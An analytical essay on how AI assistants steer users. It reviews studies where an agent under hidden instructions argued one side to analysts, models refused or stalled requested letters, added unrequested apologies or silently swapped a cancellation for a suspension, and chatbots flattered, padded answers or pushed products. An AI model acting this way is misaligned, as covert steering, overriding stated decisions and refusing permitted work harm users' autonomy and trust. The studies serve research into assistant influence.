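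The defence works well for an ad that users can see and ignore, but such ads may not earn enough. By the end of August, ChatGPT's advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, or less than a dollar a year for each of its more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Google has said that AI Mode earns less, and two weeks later four sponsored placements appeared in a single answer, according to Rijo's *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (2026). A seller should be willing to pay far more for a chatbot that persuades 61% of shoppers than for a position that persuades 22%. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that a more capable assistant makes advertising more valuable, because it better understands what the user wants, but also gives users more to lose when ads interfere with its help.

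OpenAI is already testing a way to sell persuasion without changing ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, introduces Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad talk to an agent that they will know is sponsored by the business. The closest comparison in the eBook experiment is the persuasive chatbot with a warning and labels, and 55.5% of its users chose a sponsored book.

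## Expert analysts working with an AI agent

Most people in the eBook experiment preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, so they may have been easy to steer. Professionals making decisions in their own field ought to be harder to influence. Herdagdelen and colleagues, who measured the 72-point lean effect mentioned earlier, tested this with data analysts and an AI agent. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the trial, describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

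The researchers recruited 61 analysts, of whom 50 worked with the agent and 11 chose to work without it, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report. All of them had passed a test on causal inference, the use of statistics to establish whether one thing causes another. Among the 50, 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, and 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience. But according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article, nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. They were competent practitioners rather than the "top experts" of the Chinese headline, and they were new to farming, the subject of the task.

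### A decision for a farming cooperative

Each participant acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members have signed up for its advisory programme, and the board wants to know whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The programme needs to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth expanding. Each participant wrote a report that estimated the programme's effect, gave a margin of error and recommended expanding the programme, ending it or trying it for another year. They spent about an hour on the task with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, which used Claude Opus 4.8.

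The farms had chosen whether to join. Well-run farms may have been more likely to do so, and they would have had better harvests even if the advice was useless, so the analysts could not simply compare the two groups' harvests. The analysts had to make four decisions, and the researchers had designed each one so that a competent analyst could defend either option.

The board had not said what it meant by productivity, which could be crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. To estimate the programme's effect, an analyst could compare enrolled farms with the rest and adjust for differences between them, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. The estimate could cover only the enrolled farms, which shows whether the programme worked for its users, or the whole membership, which is closer to what the board would be paying for. The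 average could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.

For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, a virtual coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. Under hidden instructions, the agent had to treat that option as its own view, bring it up when the analysis reached that point and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. Unlike Sabour's dishonest advisers, which had to promote a worse product, this agent only had to argue honestly for one of two reasonable options.

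### How often analysts followed the agent

The 72-point lean effect covers the four analytical decisions together. By the formula from the laptop example, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time (50% + 72 ÷ 2). The sample was small, but the influence was clear, with a 95% range of 60 to 83 points for the lean effect. The table shows how often participants followed the agent on each decision and the lean effect implied by the same formula.

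| Decision | Options | Followed the agent | Implied lean effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% | 80 points |
| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted comparison | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% | 62 points |

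Assuming nobody reacted against the agent by choosing the opposite, 72 of every 100 decisions would have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently. For the average analyst, that is nearly three of the four decisions in the report. Even the choice of comparison method, on which specialists in causal inference probably have opinions, depended on the coin about 64% of the time.

Many participants probably had no opinion when the agent gave its own. According to KIberblick, the agent spoke first on 77% of decisions, and on 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. Herdagdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option".

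In 38 cases, though, the analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. The researchers put the difference at 53 points (p < 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times). If the agent disagreed in about half of the 38 cases, a rough margin of error puts the difference between 30 and 77 points.

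Already having an opinion seems to protect people somewhat. The lean effect was about 53 points among analysts who had already taken a side, and the overall figure implies that it was about 76 points on the remaining decisions. However, the analysts who stated their views early may have been more sure of themselves to begin with.

One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and wrote a detailed plan before asking Claude Code to carry it out. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the decisions. 新智元 quotes the analyst's reply: "Okay, let use you recomendation".

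### Experts looking for mistakes

Analysts with more experience, more education, more confidence in their own skills or less trust in AI did not reliably resist the agent better, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, trust had been the most consistent predictor. But the study of analysts had only 50 participants, too few to rule out that any of these traits helps a little, or even a fair amount. Nearly everyone also followed the agent, so there was little variation for the traits to explain.

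Other studies differ on how much expertise helps. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the tool. In a think-aloud study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took a real company's data science hiring assessment using the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but they got less done.

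The experts in the think-aloud study were checking for mistakes, which expertise helps people find. The Greenfields analysts could check the agent's work closely and still find nothing wrong with yield per hectare. To resist the agent's lean, they would have had to ask whether they preferred the other option, which is different from checking for mistakes. KIberblick makes a similar point about software reviews, where a reviewer who looks only for errors won't notice that the agent made a design decision.

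### How small choices fixed the recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of participants recommended expansion, and when it favoured ending the programme, 36% did. In the registered analysis, this effect was 17 points, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.069).

The agent may still have had an effect. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on those raw shares is roughly ±27 points, so the result is compatible with no influence or with an effect of more than 40 points. The researchers also registered a test of whether the agent's lean could get people to contradict their own estimate, for instance by recommending expansion even though the benefit they had found was too small. They estimated this effect at 23 points, with similar uncertainty (p = 0.110).

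However, knowing which way the agent leaned on the four earlier decisions was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it could largely predict a recommendation "from the coin flips alone, before they had even started the task".

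The two results are consistent because each early choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. As an invented example, suppose the estimate starts at 3.5%, and each of the four decisions has one option that raises it by one percentage point and another that lowers it by the same amount. There are then 16 possible analyses of the same data.

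| Choices that raise the estimate | Number of analyses | Estimated benefit | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 7.5% | Expand |
| 3 | 4 | 5.5% | Expand |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5% | Borderline |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5% | End |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5% | End |

Now take an analyst whose agent happens to favour the higher option all four times, and suppose she follows it 86% of the time, independently on each decision. The chance that she makes at least three of the four higher choices is:

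0.86⁴ + 4 × 0.86³ × 0.14 ≈ 0.55 + 0.36 ≈ 0.90

She therefore has about a 90% chance of reaching an estimate of at least 5.5%, well above the threshold. A colleague whose four coins landed the other way has the same chance of reaching an estimate of 1.5% or below. One will probably tell the board to expand the programme and the other to end it, even if neither agent argues for a recommendation.

By then, the agent's lean on the recommendation itself can change little. An agent arguing to end a programme with an estimated benefit of 7.5% has a weak case, and the analyst has just calculated that figure. In the invented example, only 6 of the 16 analyses are borderline. If analysts always followed the agent in those six and ignored it in the rest, its lean would have an effect of at most 38 points (6 ÷ 16). Herdagdelen and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the estimate left little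 room for judgment.

The 82% figure is less certain than the explanation. It comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not registered, and it leaves out people who recommended a further trial year. The published shares imply that about 37 of the 50 participants recommended expanding or ending the programme. The coin flips would have predicted about 30 of those recommendations correctly, while always guessing expansion would have been right about 23 times. A larger study could easily produce a different figure. But early choices are bound to affect what analysts recommend as long as they move the estimate across the board's threshold.

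To keep people in charge, an employer might let an agent do the analysis and have an expert approve the conclusion. In this trial, the expert would have been approving a conclusion that mostly followed from choices already made. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, worries that an analysis can have correct code and calculations but still depend on decisions its author barely considered.

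### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, participants answered questions about each decision, including why they had chosen one option over the other. They could not look back at their conversation with the agent. Most remembered their decisions accurately, unlike the people in the choice blindness experiments who defended a photograph they had rejected.

When they explained those decisions, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When the researchers asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's, including 35% who considered it mostly or entirely theirs.

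They were also about equally confident whether or not they had gone along with the agent. On a scale where 0 meant the recommendation was no better than a coin flip and 100 meant they would stake their professional reputation on it, people who had followed every lean averaged 71. Those who had resisted at least once averaged 73.

Wright's conclusion that the participants were passing off Claude's analyses as their own, "apparently completely unconsciously", is stronger than the figures support. Since 52% thought the recommendation was more their own, the other 48% gave the agent at least equal credit. Only 15% of all participants mentioned the agent in their explanations, so most of that 48% must have left it out even though they acknowledged its influence.

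The wording of the question could explain much of this. An analyst asked why they measured yield per hectare will normally give a reason for choosing that measure. If a colleague had suggested it, they probably wouldn't mention the colleague either.

The repeated arguments are also weaker evidence of the agent's influence than they first appear. Difference-in-differences has only a few standard justifications, and an analyst who had chosen it without the agent would probably give one of them. Measuring the agent's contribution would require knowing how often people who had never spoken to it gave the same reasons. Nearly identical wording is better evidence that the reasons came from the agent.

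Six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on human decisions, but none suspected that a coin flip had decided the agent's opinions. They could hardly have known, because the agent argued like a colleague with a considered view. An analyst would have needed to see several other people's conversations to discover that the same agent was arguing the opposite to some of them.

### Persuaded, indifferent or deferring

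The analysts may have found the agent's arguments convincing. The agent knew the data, its reasons were sound and the analysts were new to farming, so changing their minds could have been the right response. In that case, they would naturally repeat its reasons afterwards and feel that the conclusion was their own. Even the analyst with the 40-minute plan may have thought the agent's suggestions were better, although the analyst's reply sounds more like giving way than being convinced.

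Or the participants may not have cared much which option they used. Both were acceptable, nobody had said which the board preferred, and arguing would have taken time. Someone who is happy with either of two restaurants will usually accept a friend's suggestion, and we wouldn't normally say the friend had overridden their judgment. This explanation fits the 39% of decisions on which participants said nothing either way. It fits less well when people stated a preference and then dropped it, unless they had never held it firmly.

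It was unreasonable for participants to treat the two methods as interchangeable, because the choice could decide whether the programme was expanded or closed. They could have asked the agent to run the analysis with both methods and seen how much the estimate changed.

A third possibility is that they deferred without quite realising it, accepting a suggestion because it came from a capable agent and later remembering the agent's reasons as their own. Their equal confidence fits all three explanations. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave the question open, writing that the agent's assigned preferences settled most of the analysis whether participants "were persuaded or went along".

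The most likely answer is a mixture, in which analysts without an opinion heard one good argument and, with no opposing argument to weigh it against, adopted it. A trial in which some agents stated a preference without reasons would help separate the explanations. If just as many analysts followed those agents, the arguments could not have mattered much.

### Fewer serious errors with the agent

Reviewers checked the reports for serious flaws in method or code without knowing which had involved AI. They found such flaws in 3 of the 50 reports written with the agent (6%) and in 6 of the 11 written without it (55%). The analysts with the agent also finished sooner, in a median of 65 minutes compared with 90 for those without it.

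Taken at face value, this is a large benefit. A board would rather have a valid estimate based on an arbitrary choice of measure than one that is wrong because of a coding error. The analysts working alone had to make the same four choices, and they might have made them just as arbitrarily, out of habit or training.

However, the 11 analysts who worked without the agent chose to do so, and they may differ from those who accepted it. They might be less used to new tools, for example, or less interested in finishing a paid task well. With only 11 people, the true error rate for such analysts could also be anywhere from about 28% to 79%. The gap between users and non-users is too wide to be explained by chance, but the study doesn't show how much of it the agent caused. The lean effect doesn't have this problem because a coin flip decided which option each agent favoured.

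### A planted lean and a single task

The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing which one gives the result they want, and registering late weakens that protection. The 72-point effect would appear under almost any reasonable analysis, but the late registration is another reason to be cautious about the results on the recommendation.

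Anthropic was also studying its own product. A company might be reluctant to publish evidence that its agent sways experts without their saying so, so the main result is more credible. The error comparison, which is the finding favorable to the product, has the weakest design. An independent team could repeat the trial with agents from several companies.

The task was artificial, with synthetic data and no real farm depending on the answer. The analysts also had no experience of how cooperatives think about productivity. Someone who had worked with farmers for ten years might have known at once whether to measure yield by land or by cost, and had good reason to insist on that choice.

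Most importantly, the researchers instructed the agent to take a side. An ordinary agent might ask which measure the board prefers, or lay out both options. It might also choose one without comment, which could influence the result just as much while giving the analyst less to disagree with. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. It therefore had its own lean on this task, but the trial didn't measure how much that lean would have influenced anyone.

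### When many teams use the same agent

In the trial, coin flips pushed different analysts in different directions, and anyone comparing the 50 reports could have seen that they disagreed. An agent with a consistent bias would push them all the same way. Herdagdelen and colleagues warn that "apparent consensus" between experts could then come from the model rather than from independent judgment.

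Suppose five teams study the Greenfields data separately, and each is equally likely to choose either measure of productivity. All five will choose the same measure about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). If they all use an agent that favours yield per hectare, and each team chooses that measure 86% of the time, they will agree about 47% of the time (0.86⁵ + 0.14⁵). A board that received five matching reports would reasonably take them as strong support for the result, even though the reports may match partly because the teams used the same agent.

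This calculation assumes, perhaps too pessimistically, that an agent's natural lean sways people as much as a planted one. Agent use among researchers was also still limited early in the year. In the survey reported in Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), conducted in February and March, 81% of 1,260 social scientists had tried chatbots for research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use them, so a shared lean could reach influential work first.

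A team can also bias its agent by accident. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave three commercial agents identical financial data and asked whether a signal could help investors time the market. Some runs included a sentence saying that earlier research had found a genuine signal, and others included one saying that timing was very unlikely to work. One agent, Opus, reached a positive conclusion 61% of the time with the encouraging sentence, 46% with neither and 32% with the discouraging one. For another, Terra, the figures were 87%, 68% and 34%. The encouraging sentence raised the number of positive conclusions even when the data contained no signal. A research group that puts its favourite hypothesis in its agents' standing instructions could bias all its analysts toward it.

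Herdagdelen and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI safety research, where people increasingly rely on agents to help examine other AI systems. According to IT之家, they warn that shared leans could make safety reviews less independent. If several organisations used the same model to help judge its own safety, the model's lean could explain part of their agreement.

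## Decisions users did not know the assistant had made

The Greenfields agent argued for the options it favoured, so an analyst could have argued back. Assistants settle many other questions without recommending anything. People rarely describe a task completely, so an assistant must decide whatever the request left out in order to finish the work. The result looks complete, and nothing in it suggests that it could have come out differently.

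### A day out for two parents

Suppose someone asks an assistant to plan a relaxed day in Rome for their visiting parents, who like famous landmarks and good food and don't want to walk much. The assistant replies with a timetable from half past nine until dinner. To write it, the assistant had to make several decisions about things the request didn't mention.

| Left open | What the plan assumes | What it could have been |
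|---|---|---|
| What "relaxed" means | Three sights, with breaks | One sight and a long afternoon in a café |
| How much walking is too much | Up to a kilometre at a time | Taxis from door to door |
| Budget | Lunch at €40 a head | A sandwich in a park |
| Booking | Non-refundable tickets for a set time | Deciding on the day |
| Diet | The parents eat anything | A restaurant that suits a particular diet |
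| Company | The parents go alone | Their child joins them for dinner |

The user will probably check the plan against the request. It has landmarks, good food and not much walking, so it passes. Nobody has mentioned that the parents will be eating dinner alone, so the user has to notice that unprompted. This user may not realise that the assistant made a choice at all, whereas the laptop buyer knew that it had picked three laptops and could ask for more.

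The user will also tend to base later requests on the draft. They might ask for an earlier lunch or a different museum, but they are less likely to ask for a day without museums.

### Tracing who decided what

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a tool for measuring what the user and the assistant each contributed to a conversation. A language model first splits each message into small acts, such as asking, suggesting or drafting, and identifies what the conversation is meant to produce. It then lists the requirements, conditions that the finished work either meets or doesn't, such as "include a rest stop after lunch". It records who introduced each requirement and which earlier messages prompted it. Finally, it scores each act's influence and adds up the scores for the user and the assistant, with separate totals for acts that shaped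 the goal and acts that carried it out. One of the researchers checked samples from the main steps and found 92% to 97% of the entries correct.

The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 public conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Assistants carried out nearly all of the work but did only 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping. They had a bigger role in the details, introducing 33% of the individual requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

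Even these figures leave out most of what is in the Rome table. CoTrace counts a requirement only if someone states it in the conversation, and its instructions to the model exclude one-off decisions and the content of the work itself. If the assistant writes "1 pm: lunch" next to the name of an expensive restaurant, CoTrace has no budget requirement to record.

When Kim and colleagues studied agents, which can act without saying anything first, the assistant's share of requirements fell to between 5% and 18%. They conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. But in a simulation, requiring the agent to send a message before each action raised its share from 24.5% to 42.9%. The researchers think writing messages gave the agent more chances to propose things. The agent may also have been making many of the same choices all along, but CoTrace could count them only once the agent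 announced them.

The assistant made more of the decisions when requests were vague. In another simulation, language models played both user and assistant. The assistant introduced 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions, 51% when the user steered with open questions and invitations to continue, and 70% when the user gave only tentative hints. One simulated user remarked that two navigation problems might be relevant to a literature review, and the assistant then required that the review be a single continuous narrative without subheadings. Real users may be vague in other ways, but the pattern is hard to avoid because someone has to decide whatever the user leaves open.

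### What users said when they saw the record

Kim and colleagues also had ten students use a chatbot to plan a day out for visiting parents. The students reread their conversations and rated how much they and the chatbot had each contributed. Then they looked at CoTrace's analysis of the conversation and rated the contributions again.

Nine of the ten said the analysis had helped them notice something they had evidently missed when rereading the conversation. One was surprised by "how much the tool was making decisions without me explicitly stating them". Another agreed with the final plan but said "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". A third decided to write more specific requests.

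On average, the students lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the goal by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. The question's example of carrying out the goal was "determining where to go or not to go", so they seem to have realised that they had chosen fewer of the places than they thought. Their average ratings of who had shaped the goal hardly changed, and if anything they gave the chatbot slightly less credit than before.

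Ten students are too few to show how common such misjudgments are, and the percentages on the screen may have influenced the second set of ratings. One participant also objected, fairly, that the tool gave no credit for "the cognitive work of choosing between the items". Even if a user writes only "those look good", reading five suggestions and keeping two is a real decision, though one limited to those five.

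### Why it looks like ordinary help

Some of an assistant's choices serve someone other than the user. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about eleven scenarios based on real incidents, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. In one scenario, a user asks what colour of light would help them fall asleep. Both replies recommend warm colours, but the manipulative one also lists night lights with their prices. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

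Participants recognized some types of manipulation much more often than others. Of the 34 participants, 31 objected to the night lights and 29 to a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 objected to an assistant that padded its answer to a simple coding question, and 17 to one that flattered the user about their IQ.

The paper gives two different overall rates at which participants recognised the manipulation, 83% (310 of 374 cases) and 68% (an average of 7.5 of the eleven patterns). The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer had explained the pattern. That would also fit the paper's later reference to 25 people, rather than 17, having recognised the flattery.

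Both figures probably overstate how much people notice in everyday use, because the participants could compare the manipulative reply with a neutral one and the interviewer had asked them to look for manipulation. In the eBook experiment, where people saw only one chatbot while choosing a book, most of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported no bias.

Participants who missed a pattern often thought it was normal for assistants. They mistook padding for thoroughness and flattery for good manners. Some paid attention only to whether the answer solved the problem. Others doubted their own judgment, including one who said they would assume the AI was right to put them in the top 1–2% for intelligence.

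In another scenario, the assistant congratulated a user who had stopped taking their medication. One participant found this "heart-warming" until she read the neutral reply, which suggested talking to a doctor. She then wondered whether the user might be making a mistake, which the first reply had given her no reason to consider.

Most of these scenarios involve something the assistant added, such as an advertisement, a compliment or an intrusive question. The choices in the Rome plan should be harder to spot, because any plan has to include a lunch, so a particular lunch doesn't look like an addition. Such choices are also usually innocent, whereas Shi and colleagues studied behaviour they had classified in advance as manipulative. Their recognition rates therefore can't simply be applied to the choices an assistant makes to fill ordinary gaps in a request.

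### Changing a decision the user has already made

An assistant can also alter something the user did specify. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied what happens when a user changes their mind after a long conversation. Six models each talked with a simulated executive about Alex, a senior employee the executive had removed. The executive then asked for a letter that went against the direction of the conversation, usually an offer to take Alex back.

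Some models refused or stalled. The models delivered 197 letters in total, and 71 of these (36%) contained changes the executive hadn't asked for. Most of the changes added an apology, self-blame or conciliatory language, and a few weakened the decision itself. DeepSeek V4-Pro delivered 44 of its 45 letters but made such changes in 29 of them. An apology from an executive can matter a great deal to the person who receives it, and it may also have legal significance.

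Yang blames the earlier conversation, because five of the models delivered every letter when they received the request without any history. That comparison supports his explanation of the refusals better than his explanation of the apologies, because it tested only whether the models would deliver a letter. They might also apologise when asked to write to Alex with no earlier conversation.

The models made bigger changes in a second scenario, in which a founder talked through plans to take a company public, decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses included that email. In 45, the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead.

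Yang tested whether people would send such a message in an experiment with 360 people in the United States, using a scripted assistant. Participants imagined that they had invested $10,000 in a start-up, and worked with the assistant on a letter urging others to invest. When a major investor pulled out, all the participants chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling their investment. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead. The full text appeared in the chat, but nothing pointed out the difference.

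Of those 60 people, 45 sent the suspension letter, seven got it corrected and sent a cancellation, and eight sent nothing. They rated this assistant about the same as one that had followed instructions, both on whether it had questioned their decision (2.6 against 2.5 out of 7) and whether it had tried to change their mind (2.4 against 2.6). Assistants that raised the issue openly scored between 3.9 and 5.0 on these questions.

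Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they now wanted to suspend the investment, while 11 still wanted to cancel it, so the switched letter didn't match what those 11 wanted. Such mismatches were at least as common in the group whose assistant obeyed. In that group, 53 of 60 people sent the cancellation letter, and 26 of the 60 then said they would rather suspend, so at least 19 (53 + 26 − 60) sent a letter that didn't match the view they gave afterwards.

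Many participants seem to have sent whichever letter was in front of them. This is good evidence that a finished draft can strongly influence what people do, though it only weakly supports the claim that the switch fooled them. Yang can't tell whether participants noticed the change, and acknowledges that the experiment measured intentions only after people had acted. Participants also had no real money at stake and couldn't edit the letter themselves, although they could ask for changes. Someone cancelling a real $10,000 investment would presumably read more carefully.

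### Who decides in everyday use

Evidence from real use is less controlled but covers far more people. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

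This is much what one would hope for, since people decide what to build and the agent works out how. But Claude still does about 30% of the planning. The line between planning and execution also doesn't neatly separate important decisions from trivial ones. Anthropic counts the choice of programming language as execution, though a company may have to live with that choice for years.

Users would also have trouble keeping track of everything the assistant does. A typical session has about four instructions, and each leads to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, for a total of roughly 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words.

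The study doesn't measure whether users knew what Claude had decided. It relies on a model to interpret the sessions, and Anthropic says the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable check. It also leaves out sessions that run without a user taking part, where people presumably see even less.

People are more likely to hand over personal judgments when discussing relationships and lifestyle than when programming. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week on Claude.ai, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. The most common severe problem was the risk of distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When they included moderate cases of any kind, the rate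 was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in software development.

In some of the relationship conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest. The assistant wrote complete messages, including emojis, and said how many hours to wait before sending them. These users knew they hadn't written the messages, but they may have given less thought to the decisions in them, such as how keen to sound or whether to apologise. Some came back to say they regretted sending a message. "It wasn't me" is the wording in the researchers' summaries, which are machine-written and do not quote users verbatim.

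Clear signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in only 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message have little reason to go back and tell the assistant. User ratings are also a poor guide to these problems. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when people showed signs of regretting what they had done.

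All these rates depend on the classifier's accuracy. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A classifier that rated every mild case as moderate would pass that test and could greatly inflate the 8% figure. Estimates of very rare problems are even more sensitive to mistakes. Wrongly flagging just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe would account for about 50 of the 76 severe cases in every 100,000. The classifier's mistakes included flagging users who had told the AI to call them "master" as users who treated the AI as their master.

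The researchers call their figures a broad picture rather than precise estimates. They could examine only one conversation at a time, so they usually couldn't see whether anyone took the advice. The difference between the rates for relationships and software is more believable than either rate, because the classifier's errors would have to differ greatly between the two topics to produce a gap that large by themselves.

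### Delegating the details

People use assistants so that they don't have to decide everything. Someone who asks for a plan for a trip to Rome doesn't want to choose every café and taxi. A student in Kim and colleagues' study liked skipping the search for options and concentrating on which ones made sense. A good travel agent or secretary also makes dozens of small decisions for a client, who would be annoyed to hear about each one.

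The Claude Code study supports this view. People with more expertise in a task handed over more work at a time, with each instruction setting off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. They also succeeded more often. By the study's strictest measure, people with at least intermediate expertise succeeded in 28% to 33% of sessions, compared with 15% for novices. Experts may have chosen tasks better suited to an agent in ways the study couldn't adjust for, but people can clearly delegate a lot and still be in control. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that deference isn't a problem in itself, since children reasonably defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else has authority.

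Still, more input from the assistant isn't always better. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, sessions that produced more requirements did not produce better work. Delegation works only if the assistant's guesses suit the user, or if the user can spot the ones that don't in time.

An unseen choice therefore matters more when the user would probably have chosen differently, when a wrong guess would be costly and when nobody is likely to catch it before the damage is done. As a rough calculation:

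expected cost of not asking = chance the user would have chosen differently × cost of the wrong choice × chance nobody catches it in time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant picks a restaurant for lunch in Rome and there is a 20% chance that the parents would prefer another one. Eating at the wrong restaurant would lose them €10 worth of enjoyment, but half the time they would see the menu and go elsewhere, so the expected loss is €1. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that they wouldn't want the guided tour. The tickets are €120 and non-refundable, so the expected loss from buying them is €12. If answering a question takes about €2 worth of the user's time, the assistant should ask before buying the tickets but pick the restaurant without asking.

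By the same reasoning, the Greenfields analysts needed to know about the choice between yield per hectare and yield per dollar, even if it looked technical. The calculation works less well for a message to a former partner. Choosing the words is part of what the sender owes the former partner, so a message can be wrong because the assistant chose them, even if the sender would have written something similar.

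Asking takes users' time and can also make them less likely to follow through on a decision. In one version of Yang's experiment, the assistant asked whether participants wanted to hear its view before it wrote the cancellation letter. In that version, 61% went on to send a letter, compared with 88% when the assistant wrote it without asking. Some of those who didn't may have been glad of the chance to reconsider, but they had already made up their minds and asked for a letter.

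## Ordinary AI advice with no planted bias

Most of the experiments so far planted a bias in the assistant, so they show how far it can move people when somebody wants it to. They don't show what usually happens. That depends on how an assistant leans when nobody has told it to favor a side, and on whether that lean does harm.

Ordinary assistants have one well-known bias, sycophancy, which is a tendency to flatter users and to agree with or argue for what they already favour. Unlike a planted bias, which pushes everyone the same way, sycophancy pushes people with opposing views in opposite directions. If a cautious investor hears mostly reasons for caution and a bold one hears mostly reasons for boldness, they should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this prediction in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

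### Ten decisions each, from a set of thirty

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited about 1,500 American adults in March 2026 and gave each of them ten decisions, picked at random from a set of thirty. The set came from an earlier study by other economists, so Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't select tasks that suited a particular result. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock-market fund, or giving part of $3 to a stranger.

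Participants read about each decision and said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone on about a third of the tasks. On another third, they first talked to an ordinary chatbot for two and a half to four minutes, and on the rest they talked to a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, with instructions to be friendly and brief. The sycophantic version's instructions had one extra sentence telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning. Each chat opened with a prewritten message that included the participant's leaning, which participants could edit but usually didn't.

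To measure sycophancy, the researchers had another language model check every conversation against a list of 201 arguments. For example, one argument against signing up for more paid counting work was that the work is boring. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by this measure, making 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about 38 of every 100 arguments went against the user's leaning.

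### Closer together instead of further apart

Conlon and Schwardmann's main outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of choices on each task). The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, and about a fifth smaller (0.22) after a conversation with the ordinary chatbot. The two groups moved towards each other by roughly the same amount.

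The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of them the change was at least marginally significant (p < 0.10). The gap widened by that same standard in only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, and chance alone would produce one or two such results in 30 tasks. The change in the gap did not differ reliably between moral and non-moral tasks, or between simple and complex ones.

However, the 0.22 figure probably overstates the change. Three of the tasks offered only two answers, and someone who already favours one of them can only move towards the other. Anything that made people's choices more random would therefore look like convergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those three choices with how sure people were of them, the estimate fell from 0.21 (after adjusting for differences between people and tasks) to 0.13. That is still clearly above zero, but three of the thirty tasks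 supplied more than a third of the effect.

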